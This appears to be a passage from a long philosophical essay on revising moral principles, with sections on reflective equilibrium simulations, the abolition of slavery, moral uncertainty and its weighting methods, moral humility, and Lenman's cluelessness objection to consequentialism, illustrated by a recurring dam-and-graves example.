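If different people can all reach equilibrium and still disagree, it is hard to see how equilibrium alone justifies any of their views. Freivogel's *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?* (2023) used the same model to test how often this happens. He generated 13,000 random sets of logical relations among seven sentences and ran the model on each from two random starting points. Of the 26,000 runs, 13,621 reached at least one full equilibrium, and 77 per cent of these reached only one. In 2,444 pairs, each run reached exactly one full equilibrium, but the two runs reached the same one in only 27 per cent of those pairs.

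The method did bring the paired positions closer together. Freivogel found that the two positions in a pair were consistent with each other in only 7 per cent of cases at the start, but in 31 per cent at the end. He attributes this to the demand for systematicity, because few theories imply many claims from few principles.

Some critics say that reflective equilibrium could justify anything. To test this, Freivogel took 30 sets of logical relations and started the model from each of the 2,186 possible positions. A median of 870 starting positions per set led to a full equilibrium, and these led to a median of only 22 different end positions. So the method eliminates most combinations of views. But in all 30 sets, every sentence belonged to at least one equilibrium, and so did its negation. Freivogel replies that people who disagreed this much would have a reason to revise further, which agents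 in the model cannot do because they never meet. That may be so, but the planner who wants to flood the graves could also meet people who disagree with him and find that his position still holds up.

*Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) describes agents who consider cases one at a time, as people usually do. Each agent has a model case and a tolerance for differences from it. Suppose two planners have the same model case, a dam that saves lives, pays compensation, has local consent and harms the fishery, and both accept any dam that differs from it in at most one of these four features. They then consider a dam that pays compensation and has consent but saves no lives and spares the fishery. It differs in two features, but both planners feel it is acceptable. One revises her model case so that the dam saves no lives, and the other revises his so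 that it spares the fishery. Either change is enough to admit the new dam. If the next dam saves lives, pays compensation and spares the fishery but lacks consent, he will accept it and she will reject it.

In groups of ten agents that started with different rules, almost every agent ended with a rule different from the others'. Agents converged well only if they shared a great deal, including a starting rule, a way of handling conflicts and the order in which they considered cases. More intuitions generally made them diverge more, because agents can resolve each conflict between an intuition and a rule differently. The simulation probably exaggerates the problem, since its agents never reopen a case they have decided, while people do and also argue with each other.

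All this evidence comes from very small artificial problems. In *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, Freivogel and Cacean (2024) compared four versions of the model and found that none was best overall. They report in their *Summary* that full equilibria were rather rare, and that the original measure of systematicity is flawed because it gives every theory with a single principle the top score. "Do not burn boats for fun" therefore counts as no less systematic than utilitarianism. They also note that a reconstruction of one well-known article on trolley cases needs 25 sentences, so the original model would have to compare about 850 billion sets of commitments at each step.

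### Theories as models

People who use two conflicting theories might not need to choose between them. *Modelling in Normative Ethics* (Roussos, 2022) argues that much of moral philosophy is modelling with idealized representations, as in science. An engineer who calculates the load on a dam treats the concrete as uniform. It isn't, but the answer is accurate enough for many purposes, and she knows roughly when it won't be. A philosopher may similarly assume that everyone knows all the relevant facts, or that only welfare is at stake, to study one part of a moral problem. *Normative Formal Epistemology as Modelling* (Roussos, 2021), a related paper on theories of rational belief, describes such models as "useful falsehoods" that suit particular purposes and have limited scope.

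This is more plausible than the claim that every moral theory is a model, since a utilitarian can reject that claim. A planner who believes that the dead have claims can still use a table of welfare scores to compare two sites that contain no graves. She knows what the table omits and why the omission is harmless there. She can use the table again next year and refuse to use it for the valley without changing her mind.

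Bykvist and Roussos (2025), in *A plea for modelling in ethics*, go further and recommend that philosophers use modelling more widely. *Ethical theories as methods of ethics* defends a similar pluralism. On this view, theories such as consequentialism are ways of thinking about hard problems. The theories themselves cannot be correct or incorrect, and different problems may call for different ones.

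It is hard to know where a moral model stops working. Engineers can find the limits of concrete by loading a sample until it cracks, but the planner needs a moral judgment to recognize that her welfare table does not cover graves. If she had never thought that the dead might matter, she would have used the table in the valley with complete confidence. Treating theories as models is a good way to manage omissions people know about, but it helps less with those they haven't noticed.

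### What changed minds about slavery

The abolition of slavery is useful evidence about how moral principles are revised, because it is probably the best-known case of whole societies giving one up. HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023) describes how petitions, pamphlets and a boycott of slave-grown sugar spread through Britain within a few years. The campaign stalled during the reaction against the French Revolution, then revived because activists persisted and enslaved people resisted. Parliament abolished the slave trade in 1807 and slavery in 1833.

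Abolitionists campaigned partly with new facts. They collected evidence of deaths at sea and printed a diagram of captives packed into the hold of a ship called the *Brookes*. But the people who ran the trade knew the most about it. John Newton, who wrote "Amazing Grace", had captained slave ships. The University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, an account of a lecture by the American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, reports that he was deeply religious and had no moral scruples about the trade at the time. He came to look back on it in horror only after the abolitionist movement had begun to challenge it seriously. He left the sea in 1754 and published his condemnation in 1788, so by then he had known the facts for more than 30 years.

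Abolitionists may not have needed a new principle either. Their slogan "Am I not a man and a brother?" appealed to something British Christians already claimed to believe. Cohen could say that the ultimate principle stayed the same and people stopped making an exception to it. This account fits the campaign in Britain fairly well, but not what happened after emancipation.

In *The Quest for Free Labor*, Anderson (2014) describes the societies that followed slavery in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States as experiments in free labour. In Jamaica, planters expected the freed people to keep cutting cane for wages. Many preferred to farm their own plots, and sugar production fell. Planters took this as proof that emancipation had failed, while the freed people had good reason to think it was succeeding. Anderson argues that their struggle over the terms of work was critical in shaping how people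 understood freedom. This looks like a real case of Dewey's method, since people already agreed that labour should be free and learned what that required partly through experience. She thinks such experiments are more likely to correct a society's moral biases when everyone affected can help design and interpret them.

The philosopher Philip Kitcher draws a similar lesson in *Moral Progress* (2021). He thinks moral progress consists in solving problems, and he doesn't think abolitionists detected a moral fact that earlier people had missed. Societies go wrong, he argues, when they ignore the complaints of the people who have those problems. He proposes judging a practice by what representatives of everyone it affects would agree to if they had the best available information and each sought an outcome that all could live with.

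So new voices seem to have mattered most, although enslaved people had always objected, and had often rebelled, while others refused to listen. According to 80,000 Hours, the historian Christopher Brown found no lasting moral campaign against slavery anywhere before the British one of the eighteenth century. In Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change*, he explains the timing mainly by the American Revolution and its aftermath. Abolition's dependence on such circumstances doesn't count against it, just as the luck involved in discovering penicillin doesn't count against the drug. But it is a reason to be less confident in moral experiments. Slave-owning societies tested their principle for thousands of years and, because they didn't ask the people it harmed most, mostly thought that it worked.

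### What stays fixed while principles change

Anyone who revises a moral principle needs a standard for judging whether the new one is better. Dewey relies on what people value when they understand it, Beisbart and colleagues on a weighted score, and Anderson on the experience of everyone affected. A critic can say that this standard is the real moral theory and isn't provisional.

The objection is partly a logical mistake. People need some fixed standard whenever they revise anything, but it doesn't have to be the same one every time. They can revise that standard later while holding another fixed. The Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath compared us to sailors who have to rebuild their ship at sea. They can replace any plank as long as they stand on others.

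Neurath's sailors can tell whether they are making progress because a bad repair lets in water, but it is less clear how we would tell whether we are making moral progress. In the formal model, the score never falls, but only because agents choose each change by its effect on the score. The planner who had never heard of the graves finished with a score of 0.997, almost the same as the planner who had.

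Lumer (2014) suggests a more demanding standard in *Ethical Arguments For Moral Principles*. He argues that appealing to one's own intuitions begs the question, and that a justification for a moral principle should still motivate people whatever other truths they learn. This standard would rule out the planner's support for the dam, which depends on not knowing about the graves, but not Newton's acceptance of slavery, which survived everything he learned on his ships. Lumer also requires that moral principles fulfil the function of morality, but people who disagree about whose interests morality serves will also disagree about that function.

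The case for abolition rests mainly on the claim that the experience of enslaved people counts as much as anyone's. It is hard to imagine what experience could give us a good reason to drop that claim. Defenders of provisional principles can still call it revisable in theory, but they should admit that they use it to judge experiments and have no plans to test it.

### Convenient exceptions

An official who treats "do not flood graves without consent" as provisional may find reasons to revise it just when electricity runs short. Suppose he decides 1,000 cases, of which 10 are real exceptions to the principle. If he never makes an exception, he is wrong 10 times. If he makes one whenever he feels sure, he might recognise 9 of the 10 but also make 50 unjustified exceptions, so he is wrong 51 times. Never making an exception is the better policy unless missing a real exception is more than about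 five and a half times as bad as making a false one.

Descartes's second maxim deals with most of this problem, because it lets people act firmly on a principle they doubt. The authority could review its principles every ten years and apply them strictly in between. It could also write down beforehand what would count as a failure, and give the families a say in whether one has occurred. If it also states each principle's rationale, as Väyrynen's hedged principles do, officials will find it harder to invent exceptions that the rationale doesn't support.

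How long people should wait before reviewing a moral principle depends on who suffers in the meantime and whether anyone can undo the damage. A ten-year wait is reasonable for a rule that protects graves, since the authority can still flood the valley later but can't restore the graves once it has. The same wait would have been appalling for slavery, because the people who most needed the principle to change would have had to live under it until the next review.

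## Acting under moral uncertainty, and moral humility

A planner has to decide about the dam before the review, and she may be unable to settle on one principle even for the time being. Suppose she finds a welfare theory more plausible than a consent theory but is sure of neither. She could act without revising or giving up either theory by giving each one weight according to her credence in it, which is how likely she thinks it is to be true, from 0 to 1.

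MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord defend an approach of this kind in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020). In one of their examples, Jane is choosing between foie gras and a vegetarian risotto, and would enjoy them equally. She thinks that animal welfare probably has no moral value, but she isn't certain. Only the foie gras might be wrong to order, so ordering it seems a mistake even if animals don't matter. MacAskill and colleagues call the risotto the "appropriate" choice, meaning the one that a rational and morally conscientious person with Jane's beliefs would prefer.

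### Two theories about the dam

Suppose the planner has credence 0.6 in the welfare theory, on which building the dam scores +10. She has credence 0.3 in the consent theory, on which building scores −40 because the authority would take the fishery and the graves without agreement. She keeps the remaining 0.1 for theories that nobody has conceived yet. Leaving the river alone scores 0 on every theory.

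Under the rule known as My Favourite Theory, she acts on the theory she finds most likely, so she builds. MacAskill and colleagues prefer a rule that also counts how much is at stake. They use "choiceworthiness" for the strength of the reasons for choosing an option. To maximise expected choiceworthiness, the planner works out an expected score for each option, using her credences in the theories in place of the probabilities of a flood, and picks the highest. For building, the two known theories give

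0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × (−40) = 6 − 12 = −6.

So she leaves the river alone, although she thinks building is more likely than not to be right. Building would come out ahead only if she moved enough credence from the consent theory to the welfare theory to put the welfare theory above 0.72.

This calculation assumes that a point on one theory's scale matters as much as a point on the other's. It also leaves out theories that nobody has thought of. Those theories would reverse the result only if their average rating for building were above +60, since 0.1 × 60 = 6. Nobody can estimate that average.

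MacAskill and colleagues use a medical example to show why stakes should count. Susan, a doctor, has one dose of a drug and two dying patients, a woman called Anne and a chimpanzee called Charlotte. She thinks a chimpanzee's welfare is equally likely to count as much as a human's or not to count at all.

| | Charlotte doesn't count (0.5) | Charlotte counts fully (0.5) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
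| All to Anne | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Split the dose | 49 | 98 | 73.5 |
| All to Charlotte | 0 | 100 | 50 |

Splitting the dose is slightly wrong on both theories, so Susan would know she wasn't doing the best thing. It still looks like the sensible choice, and she could never choose it by picking one theory and following it.

My Favourite Theory also depends on how people count theories. Suppose the planner notices that her welfare theory has three versions, which she finds equally plausible and which differ slightly in how much extra weight they give the worst off. Each now has credence 0.2, so the consent theory becomes her favourite and she stops the dam, even though all three versions favour building it. In 2014 Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman suggested counting two theories as one if a person is certain that she will never face a choice on which they disagree. But few people can be certain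 of that. MacAskill and colleagues imagine someone with 2 per cent credence in utilitarianism and 1 per cent in each of 98 versions of a rival view. If the versions might ever disagree, she has to follow utilitarianism even when all 98 oppose it.

In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson (2022) replies that if those versions belong together, there must be a good way of grouping theories, and defenders of the rule can adopt it. This reply seems fair, though someone still has to find that way of grouping them. He now rejects My Favourite Theory for another reason, which also affects some of its rivals.

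### Bargaining between theories

In 2009, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described another method, the parliamentary model, which he had worked on with Toby Ord. A person imagines a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to her credence in it. The delegates bargain and then vote, and she does whatever wins the vote. They bargain as if a lottery would settle each question, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes, because otherwise a majority could ignore everyone else.

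With 60 delegates for the welfare theory and 30 for the consent theory, a single vote on the dam would favour building it. Suppose the authority must also decide about a road, which scores +30 on the welfare theory and −5 on the consent theory. Without a deal, each project has a two-thirds chance of going ahead. The welfare delegates can expect ⅔ × (10 + 30), or about 27 points, and the consent delegates ⅔ × (−40 − 5) = −30. If they agree to build the road and drop the dam, they get 30 and −5 respectively, which both groups prefer.

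Each delegate looks only at her own theory's scores, so nobody has to say how the two scales compare. But the result depends on which other decisions are on the agenda and on what counts as a fair bargain when several deals would benefit both sides. The ten seats for unconceived theories also stay empty, because nobody knows how their delegates would vote.

### Putting theories on one scale

The planner's −6 is meaningful only if the scores are in the same units, and it is often hard to see what would make them so. Total utilitarians add up everyone's welfare, and average utilitarians divide that total by the number of people. We could scale the two theories so that helping someone who is alone in the world counts equally on both. In a world of eight billion, helping one person would then count eight billion times as much on the total theory, and average utilitarianism would hardly ever affect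 a decision. If we instead matched them in a world with vastly more people than ours, average utilitarianism would nearly always determine the decision.

Ted Lockhart, who wrote an early book on moral uncertainty, proposed treating the best available option as equally good on every theory and the worst as equally bad. MacAskill and colleagues object that this gives too much influence to theories that divide acts into two classes. Their example applies the rule to all possible options, not just the available ones. A woman has 99 per cent credence in a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from forcing ten billion people to live in agony up to saving ten billion lives, and 1 per cent in a theory on which lying is absolutely wrong. Under this version of the rule, a lie counts as heavily as the agony of ten billion people, so she may not lie to a murderer to save her family. The same would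 hold if her credence in the second theory were one in a hundred million.

They propose equalising the variance of the theories instead. A theory's variance is the average squared difference between each option's score and the theory's average score. We stretch or shrink each theory's scale until all the variances match. A theory that puts every option at the top or the bottom of its scale has a large variance for its range, so this method shrinks it more than Lockhart's does.

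One argument for giving moral theories equal variance is geometrical. A theory's scores for n options are the coordinates of a point in n-dimensional space. Theories on which all options score the same lie along a diagonal line and can't influence a decision. The further a theory is from that line, the more influence it has, and theories with equal variance are equally far from it.

For the dam, this method reverses the planner's decision. With only two options, equalising the variances makes the gap between building and not building the same size on both theories, so 0.6 outweighs 0.3 and she builds. Suppose the authority could build embankments instead, which score +9 on the welfare theory and −2 on the consent theory. Embankments are the best choice whether she uses the original scores or equalises the variances. A good compromise can therefore let her decide without settling how the theories'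 scores compare, but in many decisions no such compromise is available.

Variance also depends on how people count options. MacAskill and colleagues give an example in which two theories both have a variance of 54 over four options. If someone divides one option into two that don't differ morally, the variances become 59.2 and 66.2. They solve this by giving each option a size, so that dividing an option also divides its size. This works once the sizes are settled, but somebody first has to judge which differences between options matter. Von Foerster's rule about the number of choices ran into much the same difficulty.

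Gustafsson shows that refusing to compare theories has a drawback. Suppose a planner has credence 0.5 in each of theories A and B. Tomorrow she will read an argument that raises her credence in one of them to 0.6, but she doesn't know which. If it supports A, she will have to choose between an option that scores 5 on A and 1 on B, and a compromise that scores 4 on both. If it supports B, the first option will instead score 1 on A and 5 on B. Under My Favourite Theory, she rejects the compromise in either case.

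If A is true, the argument has a 0.6 chance of supporting A, so her policy has an expected score of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, whereas always taking the compromise would have given her 4. The same holds if B is true. She can therefore know beforehand, without comparing A's points with B's, that her policy is worse than always compromising on every theory she thinks might be true. It is odd that the argument she reads determines which choice she faces, but Gustafsson has a more complicated case without that feature. He extends the objection to other methods that avoid comparisons, including variance normalisation.

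A planner who sets a fixed exchange rate between theories, even an arbitrary one, avoids this trap, because a plan that is worse on every theory also has a lower total. This gives her a reason to keep to some fixed rate, but not to choose any particular one. If a point on the consent theory is worth less than half a point on the welfare theory, she should build the dam, and otherwise she shouldn't. To choose a rate, she has to decide how bad it is to take people's graves compared with leaving a town less safe, which is close to the moral question she was unsure about.

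### Domination by extreme theories

A theory that makes an act terrible enough can control a decision even if it gets very little credence. Suppose the planner gives credence 0.001 to a theory on which flooding a grave scores minus one million. That theory contributes −1,000 to the act's total score, which outweighs everything else. If a theory treats some act as worse than any amount of harm, any credence above zero is enough for it to control the decision.

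MacAskill and colleagues discuss Doug, who could save lives by lying but has 1 per cent credence that lying is absolutely forbidden. They argue that Doug should also be unsure how his theories compare. If he assumes that saving a life is equally important on utilitarianism and on the absolute theory, the ban on lying outranks everything. If he assumes instead that avoiding a lie is equally important on both, saving lives outranks the ban, because on utilitarianism it matters far more than avoiding a lie. Doug should lie if his credence in the version of utilitarianism that fits the second assumption is at least one ninety-ninth of his credence in the absolute theory.

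This gives the answer most people would want, but only by setting one extreme theory against another, so a very small credence still decides what Doug should do. The planner could instead say that a credence of 0.001 is far too high for a theory on which one grave outweighs a town. Sensible people probably do this. But she is then judging the theory by its verdicts, so her credences already reflect a moral view about graves and towns.

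### Whether moral ignorance is like factual ignorance

MacAskill and colleagues argue that people should treat moral and factual uncertainty in the same way. Moral truths may be necessary, meaning that they could not have been otherwise, but so are mathematical truths. Someone who hasn't calculated the thousandth digit of π can still reasonably pay up to ten cents for a bet that wins a dollar if the digit is 7. They also imagine a woman who thinks it wrong to eat any animal that is a person, and is unsure whether chickens are persons. She can't tell whether she is unsure about what chickens experience or about what makes something a person. It would be strange if she had to find that out before she could decide whether to eat chicken.

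Brian Weatherson, a philosopher who rejects the comparison, thinks that people who guard against moral risk have the wrong motive. A good person cares about the people her act affects, as a doctor cares about her patient when she avoids a risky drug, but someone who avoids an act only because it might be wrong seems to care about rightness itself. MacAskill and colleagues reply that a good person cares about both. They argue that if a planner came to believe that flooding graves was wrong, she would have no motive to start caring about them unless she was already concerned about acting wrongly. They add that Weatherson accepts that a person may avoid an act because it might be cowardly, so a planner could likewise spare the graves because flooding them might be disrespectful.

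Weatherson also argues from self-interest. Bob could visit an art gallery on his way home. He knows the paintings are beautiful but that he won't enjoy them, and he thinks it unlikely, but possible, that seeing beautiful things is good for him anyway. Weatherson thinks Bob makes no mistake by going straight home, even if the visit would have no downside. MacAskill and colleagues answer that a dull hour in a gallery always has some downside. If Bob had two equally easy routes home and one passed beautiful buildings, they think he should take that one. They are probably right, but so little is at stake that the example is weak evidence.

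The case for treating moral ignorance differently from factual ignorance is stronger when it comes to blame. A captain who doesn't know that there are captives in his hold has an excuse. John Newton knew about the captives in his, and saw nothing wrong with carrying them. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman argues that such a false moral belief excuses no one, because holding it is a way of caring too little about what makes the act wrong. MacAskill and colleagues agree that certainty alone is no excuse, but think that someone like Susan, who has honestly weighed all the evidence she can get, deserves no blame.

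Their reply works for Susan, but it leaves a problem about Newton. Suppose he had given credence 0.01 to the claim that captives matter as much as their captors. If the profit was large enough, he might have calculated that another voyage was appropriate. MacAskill and colleagues can say that the voyage was still wrong, since they distinguish appropriate acts from right ones. They also leave open whether the relevant credences are the ones a person has or the ones she ought to have. On the second reading, Newton's low credence would not make the voyage appropriate, but we would then need to explain why he ought to have thought the captives mattered.

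### Uncertainty about how to handle uncertainty

The planner may also doubt whether she should maximise expected choiceworthiness. If she is torn between that rule and My Favourite Theory, she needs another rule for choosing between them, and she might be unsure of that one too. Weatherson and others think this leads to an infinite regress.

MacAskill and colleagues reply to critics that although a person might be uncertain at any given level, it doesn't follow that she could be uncertain at every level at once. Human beings can hardly understand the question at the fourth level. MacAskill and colleagues suggest that she move up the levels until she reaches a rule she doesn't doubt, and use that. They admit that this gives no answer to someone who doubts every level, and that it doesn't yet cover someone who is less than certain of the rule she ends up using.

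This answer is adequate in practice, and everyone needs something like it, since even "handle uncertainty however you like" is a rule that a person might doubt. But a planner who stops at a rule because she hasn't thought to question it may just have failed to think of an objection.

### The unfinished state of moral theory

Laskowski (2017), in *Epistemic modesty in ethics*, argues that creatures like us will never know the complete true moral theory, even if there is one. His argument challenges people who would fill the gap in the planner's credences by doing more philosophy. Laskowski starts with a simple form of utilitarianism, on which each act should produce as much pleasure as possible at the time, and tests it on cases.

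A man would get 12 units of pleasure from gardening and 8 from a trip to the dump. To garden, he must first gather his tools, which lowers his pleasure by 1 unit. If he loads his truck instead, he gains 1 unit but can't then garden. Utilitarians who judge each moment separately would have him load the truck, so they need to judge sequences of acts. In another case, Alf's former fiancée invites him to her wedding. It would be best for him to go and behave himself, but if he went he would behave badly. Utilitarians therefore have to consider what he would do as well as what he could do. In a third case, two people each have buttons A and B. It is best if both press B and second best if both press A, but a mismatch is terrible. If both press A, each has done the best she can given what the other did, yet together they could have done better. Utilitarians therefore need an account of groups as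 well as individuals.

Laskowski points out that each case revealed a morally significant feature that the previous version missed. He finds the same pattern in the ethics of war, which philosophers used to divide into when to fight and how to fight, and which now also covers how to end a war and what to do afterwards. Starting from principles doesn't help, since Sidgwick kept adjusting his supposedly self-evident axioms through seven editions of his main work. Laskowski concludes that there will always be morally significant features we are unaware of. If so, nobody will ever know the complete theory, because knowing it requires believing it, and nobody will ever believe it.

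He thinks we can learn a good deal about the true theory. His conclusion is more modest than that of Cilliers and his colleagues, because he doesn't deny that a final theory exists and he relies only on the record of human inquiry. That record is good evidence that our theories are unfinished today, but weaker evidence that they always will be. Chemists, for example, kept discovering natural elements for more than two hundred years, until there were none left to find. His amendments to utilitarianism also leave its central claim about pleasure unchanged, so they are better evidence that a theory's details keep changing than that its foundations will.

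If he is right, the planner's figure of 0.1 for unconceived theories looks far too low. The complete true theory would always be among them, so they should get nearly all of her credence. She can avoid this by treating her theories as rough families. A credence of 0.6 in the welfare theory would then mean a 60 per cent chance that the true theory, whatever its details, is close enough to the welfare theory that this dam's rating would be about +10. MacAskill and colleagues allow for such partly specified theories. But she has to judge how much the missing details could change the rating, and the garden case shows that a small detail can reverse a verdict.

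She might use history to guess whether the missing theories would rate the dam high or low. New moral ideas have often given weight to people whom earlier decision-makers ignored, which suggests a low rating for a dam that takes things from fishers. But today's planners may also be ignoring children not yet born who will drown in a flood. History gives her a reason to look for neglected people, but she can't use it to estimate the unknown average.

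### Disagreement and confidence

In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, David Bourget and David Chalmers asked fellow academic philosophers about the main questions of their subject. About 37 per cent accepted or leaned towards virtue ethics, 32 per cent deontology (the view that some duties hold whatever the consequences) and 31 per cent consequentialism. Respondents could favour more than one answer. If only one of these three kinds of theory is correct, most respondents did not favour it.

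About 73 per cent of respondents accepted or leaned towards the view that there is a priori knowledge, and fewer than 20 per cent leaned against it. This gives rationalists about ethics limited support, because the question was about a priori knowledge in general. Someone could say yes because of mathematics and still think that people learn morality from experience.

Many philosophers think that such disagreement should lower people's confidence. David Christensen gives the example of two friends who add up a restaurant bill in their heads and get different totals. If both are usually reliable, neither has much reason to think that the other made the mistake. If both had checked their sums several times on paper, each could have been more confident in her own total. MacAskill and colleagues think that hard moral questions are more like the quick sum. They also cite psychological studies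 of overconfidence, in which people who said they were 98 per cent certain of something were wrong about 30 per cent of the time, and people who put their chance of error at one in a million were wrong 13 per cent of the time. We can't check moral views the way researchers could check those answers, so overconfidence in ethics may be harder to notice and correct.

In one reply to the argument from disagreement, Thomas Kelly argued in 2005 that someone who has assessed the evidence correctly need not give way just because an equally able person has assessed it badly. This may be true, but the planner can't use it unless she can tell that her own assessment is the correct one.

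Adam Elga raised a difficulty about who counts as an equal. With the restaurant bill, we can compare how accurately the friends have added up in the past. But people who disagree about abortion usually also disagree about many related questions, so each will think the other has a poor record. The family may think that a planner who sees no point in respecting the dead is a bad judge of moral questions generally, while he may think that grief has distorted their judgment. Neither can rate the other's reliability without relying on the moral views in dispute. So the argument from disagreement is weakest when people disagree about nearly everything, and stronger when two planners who usually agree about what matters reach different conclusions about this dam.

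Others object that philosophers also disagree about whether disagreement should lower confidence, so anyone who accepts the argument should also be less confident in it. That is a reason not to follow the argument mechanically, but a person could still hold that disagreement is usually some reason to be less confident.

People who disagree about moral theories can still agree a good deal about cases. In the same survey, 63 per cent favoured turning a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one, and 13 per cent opposed it. The survey is therefore a good reason to doubt one's favourite theory, but not to doubt every moral judgment equally.

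### What people mean by moral humility

Moral humility is a disposition to take account of the limits of one's own judgment when holding and acting on moral views. People use the term to mean low confidence, openness to correction, or restraint in imposing one's views, and a person can have any of these without the others.

A planner may have no confidence in her views and still refuse to listen to the family because she is tired of the subject. MacAskill and colleagues similarly distinguish confidence from stability. Someone who changes her strong opinions with every newspaper she reads is very confident but easily moved. Someone else might start with little credence that insects have rights, study the question for years, and end with just as little credence but far better grounds for it. Restraint is also separate from confidence. A vegetarian can be certain that eating meat is wrong and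 never try to stop anyone else from doing it. British abolitionists were confident that slavery was wrong and imposed that view on planters by law, and few people now think they should have shown more restraint.

A person can defend having low confidence in her moral views without a theory of what is good, because confidence concerns what she should believe. Facts about bias and past error are enough, as they are for a doctor who has often misdiagnosed patients. But the planner can't decide what to do from low confidence alone. If she doubts the consent theory and the welfare theory equally, she has no more reason to spare the graves than before.

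Justifying openness to correction takes only a little more. In another version of Susan's case, she can pay $5 for a letter from her future self explaining the moral view she will hold after years of reflection. On either of her theories, the best act is to give the drug to the right patient and keep the $5. But she doesn't know which patient that is, so she should obviously buy the letter. The planner has the same reason to seek moral information as to commission a survey of the valley, because either could change her decision. Learning for certain whether the welfare theory was true would be worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 points to her. The argument assumes that she wants to act rightly and cares more about avoiding grave wrongs than slight ones. Nearly everyone who thinks seriously about morality shares those aims, whatever theory they hold.

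She still has to decide whose corrections to listen to, because she can't read every pamphlet or attend every meeting. Anderson's work on emancipation suggests she should hear from everyone affected. But that includes the builders, who will lose out if she cancels the dam, so she also needs a view about whose losses count most.

Restraint depends most heavily on moral content. If a planner who is unsure about the graves leaves them alone and the river floods the town, the townspeople suffer the consequences of her caution, so restraint is not as neutral as it sounds. A rule of doing nothing when in doubt treats causing harm as worse than failing to prevent it. Many people believe that, but consequentialists deny it. She could instead adopt the rule that officials shouldn't impose a disputed moral view by force, but the family could reasonably ask why flooding their graves for the sake of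 total welfare doesn't break it.

Humility also isn't enough to determine which views she should consider. MacAskill and colleagues note that someone might deny that a conscientious person would ever be moved by credence in Nazi views. If the planner gives such views no weight, it is because she is sure, rightly, that they are monstrous. She can be unsure whether the dead have claims and still be certain that the fishers matter as much as the townspeople. When the family asks her to spare the valley, she can honestly tell them that she doesn't know how much graves matter, but she will still have to decide how much to risk for their sake, and she can't work that out from her ignorance.

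## Whether ignorance undermines a moral theory or only its use

A utilitarian could argue that the planner's ignorance is no objection to utilitarianism. There is a shortest route through any 50 towns even if nobody can find it, and the dam may likewise be the right choice even if nobody can work out its consequences. This defence relies on Bales's distinction between a criterion and a decision procedure.

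Utilitarians who accept the distinction can still give advice. Eggleston's *Act utilitarianism* (2014) describes the "indirect" version that R. M. Hare and Peter Railton developed. Indirect utilitarians keep welfare as the criterion but expect people to rely mostly on simple rules and good habits, because people who calculate every time make mistakes and tend to favour themselves. A planner might follow the rule "do not flood graves without consent" all her life.

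*Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that we have to settle what matters before we can ask how well we can track it. If the dam collapses in 300 years and kills a child, her death will be bad even though no engineer alive today could have predicted it. It would be odd to adopt a theory on which her death didn't matter just because the planners could apply that theory more easily.

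A drawback of splitting criterion from procedure is that someone can choose as utilitarians advise and still act wrongly by their criterion. This happens if a planner follows the rule against flooding graves without consent and the town then drowns in a flood that the dam would have stopped. Hooker, in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, agrees that consequentialists should recommend a procedure made up mostly of rules, but warns that it can be problematic to do so while giving rules no part in the criterion. Rule-consequentialists avoid the split by counting an act as right if it follows the rules whose general acceptance would have the best results. But they too have to know which rules those are. If nobody can tell which rules lead to better results, their criterion supports "do not flood graves without consent" no more than "flood whatever you like".

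### Lenman's argument from cluelessness

The British philosopher James Lenman argued in 2000, in a paper also called "Consequentialism and Cluelessness", that we are in roughly that position. His target was objective consequentialism. On the standard statement that Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, gives, a morally right action is one that has the best consequences. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman* sets out the argument in steps, which in shorter form are:

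1. Many acts affect which people will ever exist, or help to cause other acts that do.
2. Acts of this kind have vast consequences that nobody can trace, and the ones we can foresee are a tiny part of the total.
3. So if the right act is the one with the best actual consequences, we can hardly ever tell whether such an act is right.
4. Hitler's starting the Holocaust was an act of this kind.
5. So if this theory is true, we can hardly tell whether he acted wrongly.
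6. We can tell that he acted wrongly, so the theory is false.

The distinction between criterion and procedure doesn't answer this argument, because line 5 is about the criterion. Lenman objects that we know something we couldn't know if the theory were true.

A consequentialist might try to count fewer things as consequences. We often treat a causal chain as ending when someone else makes a free choice, so we don't usually say that a shopkeeper who sold a steak knife caused a stabbing. But the MIT notes point out that our reasons to relieve a famine seem the same whether a drought or a corrupt government caused it. Someone who cares about outcomes has little reason to ignore the ones that come about through other people's choices.

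The utilitarian J. J. C. Smart thought that the effects of an act die away like ripples on a pond. Greaves replies that they don't. If she stops to help an old lady across the road, she slightly delays other people, and even a few seconds' delay can change which child a couple conceives. Everything that child later does counts among the effects of her stopping. Construction traffic for the dam would likewise delay people across the whole valley and change which children they conceive.

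We also cannot expect the unseen effects to cancel out. Suppose the dam has a known benefit of 10 and 10,000 unseen effects, each equally likely to add 1 or subtract 1. These effects will partly cancel, but their total will typically be about 80 points from zero. Building the dam then has only about a 54 per cent chance of turning out better than not building it. With a million such effects, the chance falls to 50.4 per cent.

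### Judging acts by what we can expect

Greaves accepts that we can almost never know which act will have the better consequences. She thinks this matters little, because we can compare acts by their expected consequences. For every story in which building the dam leads to the birth of a tyrant, there is an equally plausible story in which leaving the river alone does. If we give the two stories equal probability, they don't change the difference in expected value, and building the dam is still 10 points ahead.

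Lenman rejects the principle of indifference on which this reply depends, which requires us to give possibilities equal probability when we have no more reason to believe one than another. The principle can lead to contradictions. If all we know about a book is that its cover has a single colour, we could divide the possibilities into "red" and "not red" and give red a probability of one half, or list ten colours and give red one tenth. Greaves answers that this refutes only the unrestricted version of the principle. Researchers who run medical trials often start from a "flat" set of probabilities, and people who rejected all such reasoning would have no grounds for trusting their doctors. Mason (2004), in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference*, doubts that anyone can defend the principle independently, but argues that we can't make practical decisions without it. If so, Lenman's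 objection counts against practical reasoning in general, not just consequentialism.

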